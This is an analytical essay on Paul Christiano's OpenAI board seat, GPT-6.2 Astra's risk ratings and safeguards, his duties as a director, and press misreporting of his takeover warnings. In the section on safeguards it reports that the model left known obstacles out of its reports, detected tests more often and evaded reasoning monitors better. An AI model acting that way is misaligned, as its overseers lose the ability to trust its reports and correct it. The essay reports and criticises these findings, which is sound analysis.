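OpenAI's main outside evaluators were at work before Christiano arrived. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment tests by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. The institute also tested GPT-6.2 Astra. The auditors OpenAI has promised to let work inside the company would add more than another round of pre-release tests, because they could watch training as it happened.

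In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before deployment and to support independent assessments. A law would make the testing harder to abandon. Developers can currently decide how much time and access their testers get, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face investigation.

On November 9, the day of Christiano's first lecture in Toronto, OpenAI signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with nine other companies and six countries. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that the declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

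The Medicare breach shows that the promise of shared alerts addresses a weakness. But the promise sets no deadline, so a company could take three months to report such a breach and still say it had kept the promise. OpenAI also announced Control Room that day, describing it on its *Safety* news page as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". Control Room would do most to reduce the risk Christiano describes if OpenAI used it on its own research.

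### GPT-6.2 Astra and its ratings

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, the day after Christiano's podcast interview. Seven weeks earlier, it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was too deceptive.

OpenAI gave Astra higher ratings than any model it had previously released in *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day. Astra is its first released model to reach High for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) lists both models' ratings. The table's last column gives the main requirements from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

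| Danger | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | What Astra's rating requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security strong enough for this level |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High | High | Strong security, plus safeguards against misuse before release |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High | Strong security |

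In general, OpenAI can release a model at High only if it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model at Critical must also have them during development. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, which the company repeated last August in *Path to Astra*. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

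The UK institute tested something close to the second condition. Its December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), found that both models took over its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. The institute had secured the network and had not planted any way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

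The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The institute still thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. It switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the results show what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what a misaligned model could do inside OpenAI, but not what an ordinary customer can do.

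The High threshold for self-improvement in the 2025 framework is lower than its name suggests. A model reaches it when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The Critical threshold requires AI to fully automate AI research, or to sustain for several months a pace at which a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. As a rough comparison, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

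OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first High model it was deploying "externally". That wording leaves open whether it was already using one internally, and Christiano thinks the danger comes from internal use.

### Whether the safeguards are good enough

OpenAI can reasonably argue that it followed its procedure for cybersecurity, because the stricter rules it set in August for isolating and monitoring Astra may be the specification that the framework requires. Critics who think the framework required OpenAI to stop can respond that pausing some of the training for two weeks barely counts as stopping. OpenAI's August announcement also contained few standards precise enough for an outsider to test.

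A company can follow the procedure without having safeguards that work. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had applied "our strongest safeguards yet". That compares them only with earlier safeguards, but under the framework they must reduce the danger enough. Safeguards can improve with every release and still become less adequate if the models improve faster.

Some of OpenAI's own results suggest that this is happening. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through them:

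- GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work.
- It showed more signs of knowing when someone was testing it.
- In some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.
- It had become less resistant in some respects to users' attempts to get around its restrictions, and OpenAI adjusted when it refuses high-risk requests.

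The second result weakens confidence in the first. If a model can detect that it is being tested, a steady score may show only that it behaves well in tests. Christiano would expect that from both a well-aligned model and a misaligned one with a long-term goal, so the tests are becoming less useful for distinguishing them.

Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had reached High for self-improvement, and for adding monitoring and alignment checks. He did not expect these measures to be enough "if it mattered most". He conceded that monitors which see both a model's reasoning and its actions could, for now, still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI had called for monitoring, alignment and security to reinforce each other so that it would not depend on any one of them.

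The main requirement for self-improvement under the 2025 framework is security against theft. OpenAI says it has strengthened its security, but Christiano, who has a better view of the company than most people, said the day before the release that unsophisticated outsiders had recently been inside its systems. If he is right about how far they got, it is hard to believe OpenAI's security was strong enough by then, although the company may have protected its models better than its code.

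OpenAI has probably done what its framework literally requires for the release. It is much more doubtful that the safeguards reduce the risk enough, particularly for a misaligned model working inside the company. No outsider could confirm that they do from the evidence OpenAI has published. A safety case for GPT-6.2 Astra, with METR or another evaluator free to criticize it in public, would be a much better test than the system card alone.

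### Whether Christiano or the committee influenced the changes

OpenAI's monitoring, documentation and disclosure all improved after Christiano joined, but he did not necessarily cause the improvements, because several of the changes were under way before September 9.

| Change | Date | Known link to Christiano or the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Hugging Face incident | July–August | OpenAI said the committee oversaw it; Christiano had not joined |
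| Two-week training pause and wider monitoring | Announced August 18 | None known for the committee; Christiano had not joined |
| Decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | None known |
| Guidelines for safety cases | September 28 | None known; OpenAI linked them to Pachocki's essay |
| Publication of 19 misbehavior cases | By October 16 | None known |
| Monitoring of all Astra-level training runs | Reported October 29 | None known; OpenAI had announced most of it in August |
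| Paris Call and Control Room | November 9 | None known |
| Safeguards for GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | None known |

The committee is the most likely to have influenced the Hugging Face review, because OpenAI named the committee at the time, but "oversight" could mean anything from directing the investigation to receiving a briefing. Pachocki, whose essay OpenAI cited, is the clearest influence on the safety guidelines.

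Much of a director's influence is private, so Christiano may have done more than anyone outside OpenAI knows. He may, for example, have asked a question that led to a test or persuaded managers to publish a case. Kolter's testimony in May revealed delays the public had not heard about, and similar evidence may emerge about this autumn.

Christiano's part in the release of GPT-6.2 Astra is also unclear. The committee could have held it back and evidently did not, but nobody has said whether the committee voted, what Christiano advised, or whether he thought the safeguards were good enough.

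## What a sitting director may say in public

Christiano has not said what he advised on the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. He probably can't, because directors have to keep a committee's discussions confidential. He can speak much more freely about AI risk in general. Most of his November remarks are clearly within what a director may say, though one comes close to the limit.

### The private-citizen disclaimer

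According to Constantin, Christiano stressed on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he was speaking as a private citizen and not reporting the board's views. Patel gives the same caveat in his written introduction to the interview.

The disclaimer mostly states what was already true, since a Delaware board acts by voting and no single director can speak for it without its authorization. But many listeners don't know this, and some might have taken Christiano's call for labs to stop improving their training algorithms as a sign that the Foundation was about to order it. He also kept a post advising the US government, so the phrase "private citizen" makes clear that he isn't announcing government policy either.

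A director who speaks as a private citizen has the same duties on a podcast as in a board meeting. If Christiano had described an unpublished safety test to Patel, he could not have defended himself by saying he spoke as a private citizen.

The disclaimer also can't stop people from hearing Christiano as an OpenAI director. Constantin's headline calls him an "OpenAI board member", with the disclaimer directly underneath. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026), which covered the Toronto lecture, also calls him a board member but includes no disclaimer. The public has a sensible reason to care about his position, since a director sees things that outsiders don't. When he says he is worried, people will wonder whether something inside OpenAI worried him, and they can't tell from a disclaimer.

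### Duties under Delaware law

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit, and Delaware law gives the foundation's directors roughly the same duties as the directors of a business. The duties differ mainly in whom they serve. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charitable foundation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets.

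The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and think before they decide. Courts generally find a breach only when directors were grossly negligent. This duty hardly limits what Christiano can say in public, but his public statements may lead people to expect more of him in private. A director who tells an audience that AI is the most likely thing to kill them, and then approves a model without asking hard questions, would struggle to justify the approval.

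The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the organization, not for themselves or anyone else. It doesn't require them to agree with management or praise the company. Christiano would breach this duty if he used his seat to help a competitor or enrich himself. The closest thing he has to a personal interest is ARC, the research nonprofit he runs, which might attract more donations if people worried more about AI. That is a weak objection to his warnings, because he held similar views long before he joined the board and his role at ARC is public.

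A director's duty of loyalty includes confidentiality. Directors may not reveal private information they get through their position when that would harm the organization, even after they leave. Most large organizations also have a written confidentiality policy. Christiano is also an observer at the company. Observers usually owe a company none of the duties that its directors do, so companies commonly have them sign a confidentiality agreement. If OpenAI did this, what he may say about the company's board meetings depends mainly on that agreement.

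An AI takeover would defeat the Foundation's mission of making AI benefit all of humanity. If Christiano honestly believes that a takeover is a serious risk and that public pressure would reduce it, then warning people serves the mission, even if it embarrasses OpenAI or drives away customers. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI says that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. The Charter isn't law, but it makes it awkward for OpenAI to complain that a director put humanity first.

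The best argument against such warnings is that directors have a duty to protect the Foundation's assets, which are mostly its stake in OpenAI. If a director's warnings lowered the value of that stake, roughly $167 billion, by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than it planned in March to spend over the following year. Nobody has shown that Christiano's remarks had any such effect. Even if they did, the assets exist to serve the mission, and a court would be reluctant to second-guess a director's honest judgment about how to serve it.

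The Foundation would also find it hard to call his warnings disloyal because it knew about them. Christiano published his first risk estimates on the day the Foundation announced his appointment, and it had chosen him partly for his willingness to challenge prevailing assumptions.

The law almost certainly allows Christiano to warn the public about AI risk, and the foundation's mission gives him a good reason to do it. It is much harder to argue that he has a legal duty to speak out, because a director can also serve the mission by persuading colleagues in private. Many people who run nonprofits think this should come first. Directors can talk to the chief executive, the staff and one another, and they usually get more done that way than by complaining in public. On this view, they should go public only when something is badly wrong and they have failed to fix it from the inside.

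The mission is also a poor excuse for disclosing secrets. Anyone who leaks a document can say that humanity needed to see it, and a committee whose members all reasoned that way would soon stop receiving documents. If Christiano found that OpenAI was breaking the law or its promises to the attorneys general, he could report it to one of them, which would be much easier to defend than disclosing it on a podcast. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but a part-time director of the nonprofit probably doesn't count as an employee.

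Christiano may be less free to speak publicly if OpenAI goes ahead with its delayed stock market listing. US securities law restricts what a company and those acting for it say around a share offering, because their remarks could count as unapproved advertising. Lawyers usually tell everyone close to the company to say little. An investor might take Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year as a reason to buy shares, even though he meant it as a warning.

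### Opinions and inside information

Whether Christiano may say something in public depends more on the information behind it than on whether he presents it as an opinion. He can freely forecast the future of AI from published research, and he can criticize OpenAI for things it has admitted, such as its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He can't reveal unreleased test results, unfixed security holes, release plans or how other directors voted.

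A risk estimate can reveal inside information without mentioning it. Suppose a director would put the risk over the next year at 5% after seeing reassuring internal tests and at 20% after seeing alarming ones. Anyone who knew this could tell from the estimate which kind of results the director had seen. Nobody knows Christiano's reasoning that precisely, so the public could learn only a little from his estimates. But the possibility of disclosure is still a good reason for him to explain which public evidence changed his mind.

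Christiano explained his warnings in November by citing mathematics results and a METR finding, both of which were public. He also held his broader view before he joined the board. Mowshowitz remarked that, apart from the timing, Christiano described a world remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016.

Christiano's remarks about security came closest to disclosing something a director should keep confidential. The intrusion at OpenAI wasn't a secret, since Patel cited researchers who had used Anthropic's Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code. But Christiano also said how much the intruders could have taken, which a safety and security committee would hear about in private. He was free to say this if he worked it out from public accounts, but it would be much harder to justify if he learned it from a committee briefing, even though the remark would help a thief very little.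 He made the same claim about Anthropic, where he isn't a director, which suggests that he had sources outside OpenAI's boardroom.

Refusing to comment can give something away too. When someone asked the alignment researcher William Saunders why he had left OpenAI in February 2024, he answered "no comment", and readers tried to work out what that implied. Christiano would have the same problem if he praised the safeguards on one model and declined to discuss the next. The safest policy for a director is to refuse to discuss any unreleased or recently released model, whether the news is good or bad. That protects secrets, but it also keeps the public from hearing his opinion when it would be most useful.

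### Helen Toner and the 2023 board

A director can face consequences for speaking publicly even when the law allows it. In October 2023 Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI's nonprofit and a researcher at Georgetown University, published a paper with two co-authors on how governments and companies show that they mean what they say about AI. They argued that a promise is more believable when whoever makes it stands to lose something by it. They wrote that Anthropic had shown restraint by holding back its chatbot until a competitor released a similar one, while OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT had encouraged other companies to rush. They also thought the excitement over ChatGPT had overshadowed a report OpenAI had published on GPT-4's risks.

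Altman objected to the paper, telling colleagues that it could hurt OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating the company and that any criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis and later apologized to the board for not anticipating how people might read it.

Altman then talked to other directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When they compared these conversations, some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. Toner said on the TED AI Show podcast in 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board. A person familiar with Altman's side told the New Yorker that Altman admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to get a board member removed but denied trying to manipulate the board.

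Toner's seat was valuable because the board had only six members. To remove her, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who were both on the board, needed a third vote from the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. With Toner voting for herself, the result would have been a 3–3 tie. If she had to stay out of the vote, Altman's side would have won 3–2 and could then have pressed for a friendlier replacement. Instead, Sutskever joined the directors who wanted to fire Altman, giving them a majority. Toner lost her seat when Altman returned.

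Toner says the paper was only one episode in a longer conflict, and that the directors had been discussing for more than a month whether to fire Altman. She says he had withheld information for years, sometimes lied outright, and repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She says two executives told the board in October that they did not trust him, but have since tried to back away from what they said.

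Bret Taylor, who took over as chair, replied that he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting the matter. He pointed to an outside law firm's review, which had concluded that the old board did not fire Altman over unsafe products, rushed development, money problems or misleading statements to investors and customers. He added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. His reply doesn't contradict much of what Toner said, because her central complaint was about what Altman told the board. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how well it examined that complaint.

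Christiano is in a better position than Toner was. Her paper compared OpenAI unfavorably with a named competitor, while he mostly criticizes the whole industry, and he named Anthropic alongside OpenAI when he complained about security. By September Altman had changed his position and was calling for AI development to slow, as NPR reported, and Pachocki had published his own warning. So a general warning from a director no longer contradicts what OpenAI's leaders say.

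In 2023 one seat could decide who controlled OpenAI. Christiano has only one vote in eleven, so his opponents would also gain much less by removing him, but he would have little protection if Altman and the other directors did turn against him.

Christiano has gone further than Toner in one respect. He wants OpenAI to stop some of its most valuable research, possibly for a year, whereas her paper analyzed what companies had already done and did not ask OpenAI to give anything up. If he began to win support for this inside the company, its leaders might be less tolerant than they have been of his forecasts.

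Managers could also retaliate more quietly, by telling him less. Toner says Altman was the old board's main source of information about the company. The current committee also depends on what managers tell it, and they may be less frank with someone they expect to give podcast interviews. Delaware law gives directors a broad right to inspect their own corporation's records, but Christiano is a director of the Foundation, and most of the records he would want belong to the company.

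The old board also showed that a director can say too little. When it fired Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" and gave almost no details. Most of the staff then sided with Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who thought the directors meant well but made the wrong decision, said that once they fired him they owed everyone affected a clear and convincing explanation. If Christiano ever resigns in protest, he will face the same problem, and he would do well to work out beforehand how much he can lawfully say.

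### Richard Ngo's objection

The sharpest criticism of Christiano's decision to join OpenAI's board came from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Ngo wrote in September that he was "sad and disappointed" by the news. He said that affiliation with OpenAI had historically led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave in ways that lacked integrity.

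Ngo thinks AI companies have captured much of the AI safety community, and that researchers cannot fix this until they are willing to talk plainly about what the companies are doing. He took Christiano's decision as a commitment not to talk plainly about it. Ngo also gave up his membership of Constellation, a research center in Berkeley where many AI safety researchers work. Christiano was only one member, but Ngo regarded him as the biggest single influence on Constellation's strategy and expected him to remain so.

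On the forum LessWrong, where Christiano had also posted his statement, one commenter questioned whether he still had that much influence. The commenter thought he had largely stopped writing there when he joined the government and had already given up his public voice for a role in a powerful institution. The commenter didn't think this was a bad policy in general, since some thoughtful people could join such institutions and talk sense to them from within while others stayed independent and spoke to the public.

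Another participant asked why anyone should accept that these two roles exclude each other, and had trouble naming an independent writer with views like Christiano's. The participant thought of Geoffrey Irving, but he writes far less than Christiano used to. A division of labor works poorly if nearly everyone with a certain kind of expertise takes the inside job.

One of Christiano's defenders thought any technical work for OpenAI was unethical but considered a seat on the safety committee defensible, trusting him to resign and say why if he concluded that the role was doing no good. This defense depends on his willingness to speak up at a bad moment, so people next argued about his record of speaking up.

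Christiano had added notes on public communication for LessWrong's readers. Those who replied took him to mean that he had softened the statement's tone because he was a director. One found it funny that he would do this just weeks after crimes by AI agents had been front-page news. Another thought the disclosure was useful because readers could adjust for it and imagine the blunter version. A third said that most people who join a board accept some such compromise, and that the statement was still stark compared with Christiano's earlier writing.

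Telling readers that he has softened his tone is more honest of Christiano than softening it without saying so. Readers can then guess that he is more worried than he sounds, but they still can't tell what criticisms he left out.

The September statement gives Ngo some support. Christiano criticized "the AI industry in general, including OpenAI", but his praise was more specific. He wrote that he was encouraged that the committee's other members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership were taking the risks seriously. He may well have meant it, and a new director would naturally be polite about future colleagues. But a reader who heard only specific praise and general criticism would get too favorable a picture of OpenAI.

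Ngo's claim about affiliation is too strong if it covers everyone at OpenAI. Leo Gao, who works there, has repeatedly said it is really bad to race toward superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe. Pachocki's essay is another counterexample. But three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired wrote in October that their former colleagues were afraid to speak. Both can be true if OpenAI tolerates alarming opinions about AI but is less tolerant of criticism of its own decisions. Ngo's prediction about Christiano would also be most likely to come true on the subject of those decisions.

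### The agreement he signed in 2021

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. They couldn't acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster, refused to sign when he left that year, risking equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

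After reporters revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and said it would release former employees from agreements that bound only them. Some observers doubted that everyone had received the notice.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to find out which former OpenAI staff were still bound by non-disparagement agreements. Because people who were bound might be unable to say so, the post listed former staff in important positions and encouraged any who were not bound to say so publicly. Silence from the rest would then be informative. Christiano was on the list as head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The post argued that it was hard to trust people to evaluate AI companies if they had a strict legal obligation not to criticize one of them.

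Christiano did not address the question in public until September 2026, when LessWrong users raised it again. He then confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement, gave a timeline of events, and analyzed what had gone wrong. One user had called his silence evidence against his willingness to blow the whistle. Another found his explanation pretty reasonable.

Christiano could not have spoken before May 2024 without breaking the agreement, but his silence over the next two years is harder to excuse. By then the terms were public, OpenAI had promised to release people, and he was helping the government test the company's models. A short statement would have settled the matter. As a government employee, he may have needed permission to make one, and perhaps he thought OpenAI's promise had made the question moot. Still, his silence is the best evidence for Ngo's view of him in particular,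 because he kept quiet about something the public had good reason to know.

Another user pointed out that, according to one summary, the non-disparagement agreement also included a lifelong promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with employees, suppliers, investors and others. If read broadly, that promise could stop someone from advising a researcher not to take a job at OpenAI. Christiano replied that he disagreed with the summary's legal and practical analysis. Asking OpenAI to stop improving its algorithms doesn't look like interference with any of those relationships, and his November remarks suggest that he doesn't feel obliged to stay silent.

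He also said that he had no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST and has none now. OpenAI therefore can't threaten to take equity from him, and he doesn't gain financially if its shares rise, so he is more independent than an employee whose savings depend on the company. But he could still lose his seat, his access to information and his colleagues' goodwill, which all matter to someone who joined in the hope of reducing the risk from inside.

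### What he said and left unsaid in November

Christiano's November statements contradict the strong form of Ngo's prediction, that he had committed himself not to speak plainly about AI companies. In September he wrote that developers could improve safety by "slowing development as necessary". In November he went further, saying that they should stop some of their work immediately. He also said that outsiders with little skill had been inside OpenAI's systems, which no company would want a director to say in public.

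A narrower version holds up better. Reports and summaries of the lectures and the podcast mention several other subjects, but they mention no answer from Christiano to these questions about OpenAI:

- whether he thought GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released the day after the podcast came out, had adequate safeguards
- whether OpenAI's security met the standard that its own framework sets for such a model
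- whether he had asked the committee or the company's managers to adopt the stop he was recommending
- whether Altman or anyone else at OpenAI supported it
- whether the committee had delayed or changed anything since he joined
- whether OpenAI had treated the three fired safety researchers fairly
- whether he still found its leadership as encouraging as he had in September

Constantin noted that Christiano did not say where anyone stands on the fourth of these. Christiano may have touched on some of the others in three lectures and a podcast of more than an hour and a half, but the press would probably have reported a clear criticism of OpenAI's management.

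Confidentiality explains several of the gaps, but not all of them. Christiano couldn't properly describe the committee's work or reveal a colleague's view, and GPT-6.2 Astra had not yet been released when the podcast came out. But OpenAI's framework is public, and so is much of the evidence about its safeguards, so he could have said whether he found the published case convincing. The researchers' letter was public too, though a director who commented on it might complicate a legal dispute.

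He may have kept quiet on those subjects because he was satisfied, because he thought he could do more in private, or because he was reluctant to embarrass people he works with. Only the last explanation would fully confirm Ngo's fear, but the public could not tell from his silence which one was true. Even staying quiet to work in private has a drawback, because a director can always justify saving his influence for a more important fight, and colleagues who know this have less reason to fear that he will speak.

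Christiano could reduce the doubt without revealing secrets. He could promise now that if he resigns over safety he will say so, even if he can't give details. He could also borrow the idea behind warrant canaries and state every few months that he is still free to raise concerns and still thinks his seat is useful, so that people would notice if the statements stopped. OpenAI's lawyers might object that stopping them would disclose confidential matters, so he would do better to get the board's agreement first. The Foundation would have a hard time explaining a refusal, because it appointed him as an independent voice.

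## How the warnings were reported and answered

Journalists described Christiano differently in September and November, although he was making much the same argument. In September they presented him as a worried outsider joining OpenAI. Axios called him an "AI safety official" in its headline. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch report, was blunter, and a Ukrainian version by Dmytro Syzov (2026) called him a well-known fighter against AI. By November most headlines called him an OpenAI board member, and his position made his forecasts newsworthy.

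### His title in the headlines

Four of the five main reports in November mentioned Christiano's board seat in the headline. Gibbs in Newsweek and Dellinger (2026) in Gizmodo, in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely...*, led with his remark about the most likely cause of death. Wilkins in Futurism led with a quotation that was not Christiano's, and Constantin in The Next Web led with a 10% risk of takeover. In the fifth, Wells, a Canadian political journalist, called him "a top AI researcher" under the headline and mentioned the board only in the article.

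Christiano is a director of OpenAI's nonprofit and has no vote on the company's board. The phrase "OpenAI board member" leaves out this difference, which affects how fair the criticism of him was. Dellinger wondered why people like him keep building "the death machine", and Wilkins described him as having "decision-making power at one of the top AI labs in the world". Christiano does not build OpenAI's models, and other directors can outvote him.

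Other people made similar or more alarming forecasts that month but got less attention in the same coverage. Dellinger also quoted the forecaster Eli Lifland, who was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3–12 months, and Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, who was more pessimistic still. Both appear well down in an article about Christiano. Futurism mistakenly attributed Shlegeris's sentence to Christiano and used it as the headline. The wording was nearly the same in both articles, and the main difference was the supposed speaker's job. Christiano's position very likely helped the sentence become a headline, though Futurism may simply like stronger headlines than Gizmodo does.

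Christiano's connection to OpenAI drew press attention to his warnings even before he joined the Foundation's board. Fortune (2023) reported that he had warned of a "full-blown A.I. takeover scenario" on the Bankless podcast. It introduced him as the former head of language model alignment on OpenAI's safety team, though he had left the company two years earlier.

### Conditions and the disclaimer

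The five reports differ a lot in how much of Christiano's reasoning they include. The most important condition is on his estimate that a takeover within three years is a coin flip, which assumes that companies build AI as fast as they can.

| Report | Date | Claim in the headline or subheading | Conditions on his estimates | Private-citizen disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs, Newsweek | November 11 | An AI accident is the most likely reason "you" will die | None, and no probabilities | Published before the podcast |
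| Dellinger, Gizmodo | November 12 | An AI accident is the most likely thing to kill his audience | Yes, with the September figures | Published before the podcast |
| Wells | November 12 | AI "will probably kill most of us" | Yes | Published before the podcast |
| Wilkins, Futurism | November 16 | People could be "dead or enslaved" in a year | Only inside a quotation | None |
| Constantin, The Next Web | November 17 | The risk of a takeover next year is about 10% | Yes | Directly under the headline |

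Christiano gave the disclaimer on the Dwarkesh Podcast on November 16, so the first three writers could not have reported it. Wilkins's article came out that same day, and only Constantin wrote after the interview was available.

Gibbs quoted Christiano accurately but changed who he was talking about. Christiano had said "most people in this room", which became "you" in the headline. The article also weakened another of his claims by suggesting that AI "may try to take over" within three years. Christiano had said there was a high risk of a takeover, meaning a successful attempt.

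Dellinger's article is flippant, but a careful reader would learn more from it. Dellinger gives the 4% and 15% estimates and reports that Christiano called them subjective and does not expect companies to build as fast as they can. He joked that this made the end of humanity more like a dice roll than a coin flip. The comparison is accurate, since the chance of rolling any one number is about 17%, close to Christiano's 15%. Search engines and social media showed a more urgent headline, *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*, so people who saw only the link got the scariest version.

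The subheading on Wells's article says AI will "probably kill most of us", which goes further than Christiano did. "Probably" means a chance above 50%. Even on the fastest path, Christiano gave only even odds of a takeover within three years, and he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in one. But Wells also printed long passages of the lecture, including the condition Christiano attached to the even odds, so readers could see the mismatch.

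Constantin was the most careful of the five. Even so, "about 10%" is a little firmer than what Christiano said.

### The "dead or enslaved" quotation

Shlegeris, not Christiano, wrote the words in Futurism's headline, in a post on X. He saw "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year, misaligned AI would prevent people from going about life normally. They might be dead, enslaved, or suffering collateral damage, for example from released bioweapons or a major war.

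Dellinger quoted the post in full on November 12, right after giving Shlegeris's name and job. Four days later Wilkins, citing Dellinger's article, quoted most of the same sentence but attributed it to Christiano with the words "Christiano continued". Wilkins placed it between two things Christiano had said, the coin flip and the remark that the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. In Toronto that remark was about the next three years, but right after Shlegeris's sentence it seems to mean that new policies would barely reduce a one-year risk of 20%.

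The article has two smaller errors. It applies the coin flip to "the next year or so" instead of three years, and it says Christiano predicted that AI accidents would be people's most likely cause of death within months, though he gave no such date. Wilkins linked to a recording of the lecture and quoted more of the coin-flip remark than Dellinger had, so the other quotation should have been easy to check.

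The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal (2026) repeated the story the next day, citing Futurism. Its headline, in translation, was that an OpenAI board member says we could end up enslaved or dead within a year. The article presents the 20% as Christiano's more specific assessment of the risk, though he never gave that number. It also narrows Shlegeris's claim to a 20% chance that people will die or end up in slavery, leaving out the wars and other collateral damage.

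The false figure of 20% is five times the 4% that Christiano gave in September for one year, and about twice the figure he suggested on the podcast. But Shlegeris's estimate included disasters that could happen without a takeover, so he and Christiano could agree completely about takeovers and still give 20% and 10%. The quotation exaggerates Christiano's stated view, but he would not find the number absurd, since he thought the risk would be well above 10% at full speed.

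Attributing the 20% estimate to Christiano is still a harmful mistake. A reader who thinks a member of OpenAI's safety committee gave that figure may reasonably suppose he had seen something alarming in confidential tests. Shlegeris has no seat on that committee, although Redwood staff have had unusual access to OpenAI through their outside investigations. When Christiano next gives his own, lower estimate, people who saw the headline may think he has backed down.

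Neither Futurism's article nor 24 Kanal's carried a correction on November 17.

### Whether he should resign

Wilkins, Dellinger and 24 Kanal all asked, in different ways, why Christiano was still on OpenAI's board if he believed this. Wilkins compared him to Miles Dyson, the engineer in *Terminator 2* whose work leads to humanity's destruction, and imagined Dyson learning this and going back to the office. Wilkins thought people who believed such things should be "ripping the wires out of the walls". Dellinger wanted more than warnings and promises of better oversight, and asked at what point Christiano would "pull the lever".

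Christiano cannot stop OpenAI's training runs alone. They would continue if he resigned, and to stop them as a director he would need the votes of people who also help run the company. Four days after Dellinger's article, he asked for more than Dellinger had given him credit for, calling on labs to stop improving their training algorithms. That is an unusually large demand for a director to make of a company his own board controls.

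The best argument for Christiano staying on the board is that OpenAI would build the same models without him. The Foundation could give his seat to someone less worried, who would ask fewer questions before a release. As a member, he can question managers, read evidence that outsiders never see and vote on whether to hold a model back. The seat is valuable if, as he wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, developers have a lot of power to improve the situation on their own by strengthening safeguards, sharing evidence about risk and working towards common safety standards.

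A LessWrong user replied to the statement by asking what would get done with Christiano on the board that had not been done before. That question would be a good test of this argument, but there is no answer yet in the public record.

The best argument for Christiano leaving the board is that his presence makes OpenAI look safer than it is. The day after his appointment, Rahmoune (2026) told French readers in *OpenAI : un chercheur catastrophiste sur l'avenir de l'IA rejoint le conseil d'administration* that OpenAI was starting to take AI safety seriously, and cited the appointment as proof. Christiano had said he was not endorsing OpenAI, but the article shows that such a statement can have little effect when the appointment itself is the news.

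Two days later, Begeek, another French technology site with similar readers, published *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026). The article called the appointment a very political signal and not a comforting one, because it came just as OpenAI faced new criticism of its safety procedures. By November, the headlines about Christiano are unlikely to have improved OpenAI's reputation. Any legitimacy he lent the company was probably greatest in his first few weeks, when people knew he had joined but had not yet heard him warn about a takeover as a board member.

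Christiano's example may matter more to other researchers than to the general public. Someone deciding whether to take a job at OpenAI might reason that if he can work with the company, so can they. A few bad headlines would not weaken that effect, which is part of what Richard Ngo objected to.

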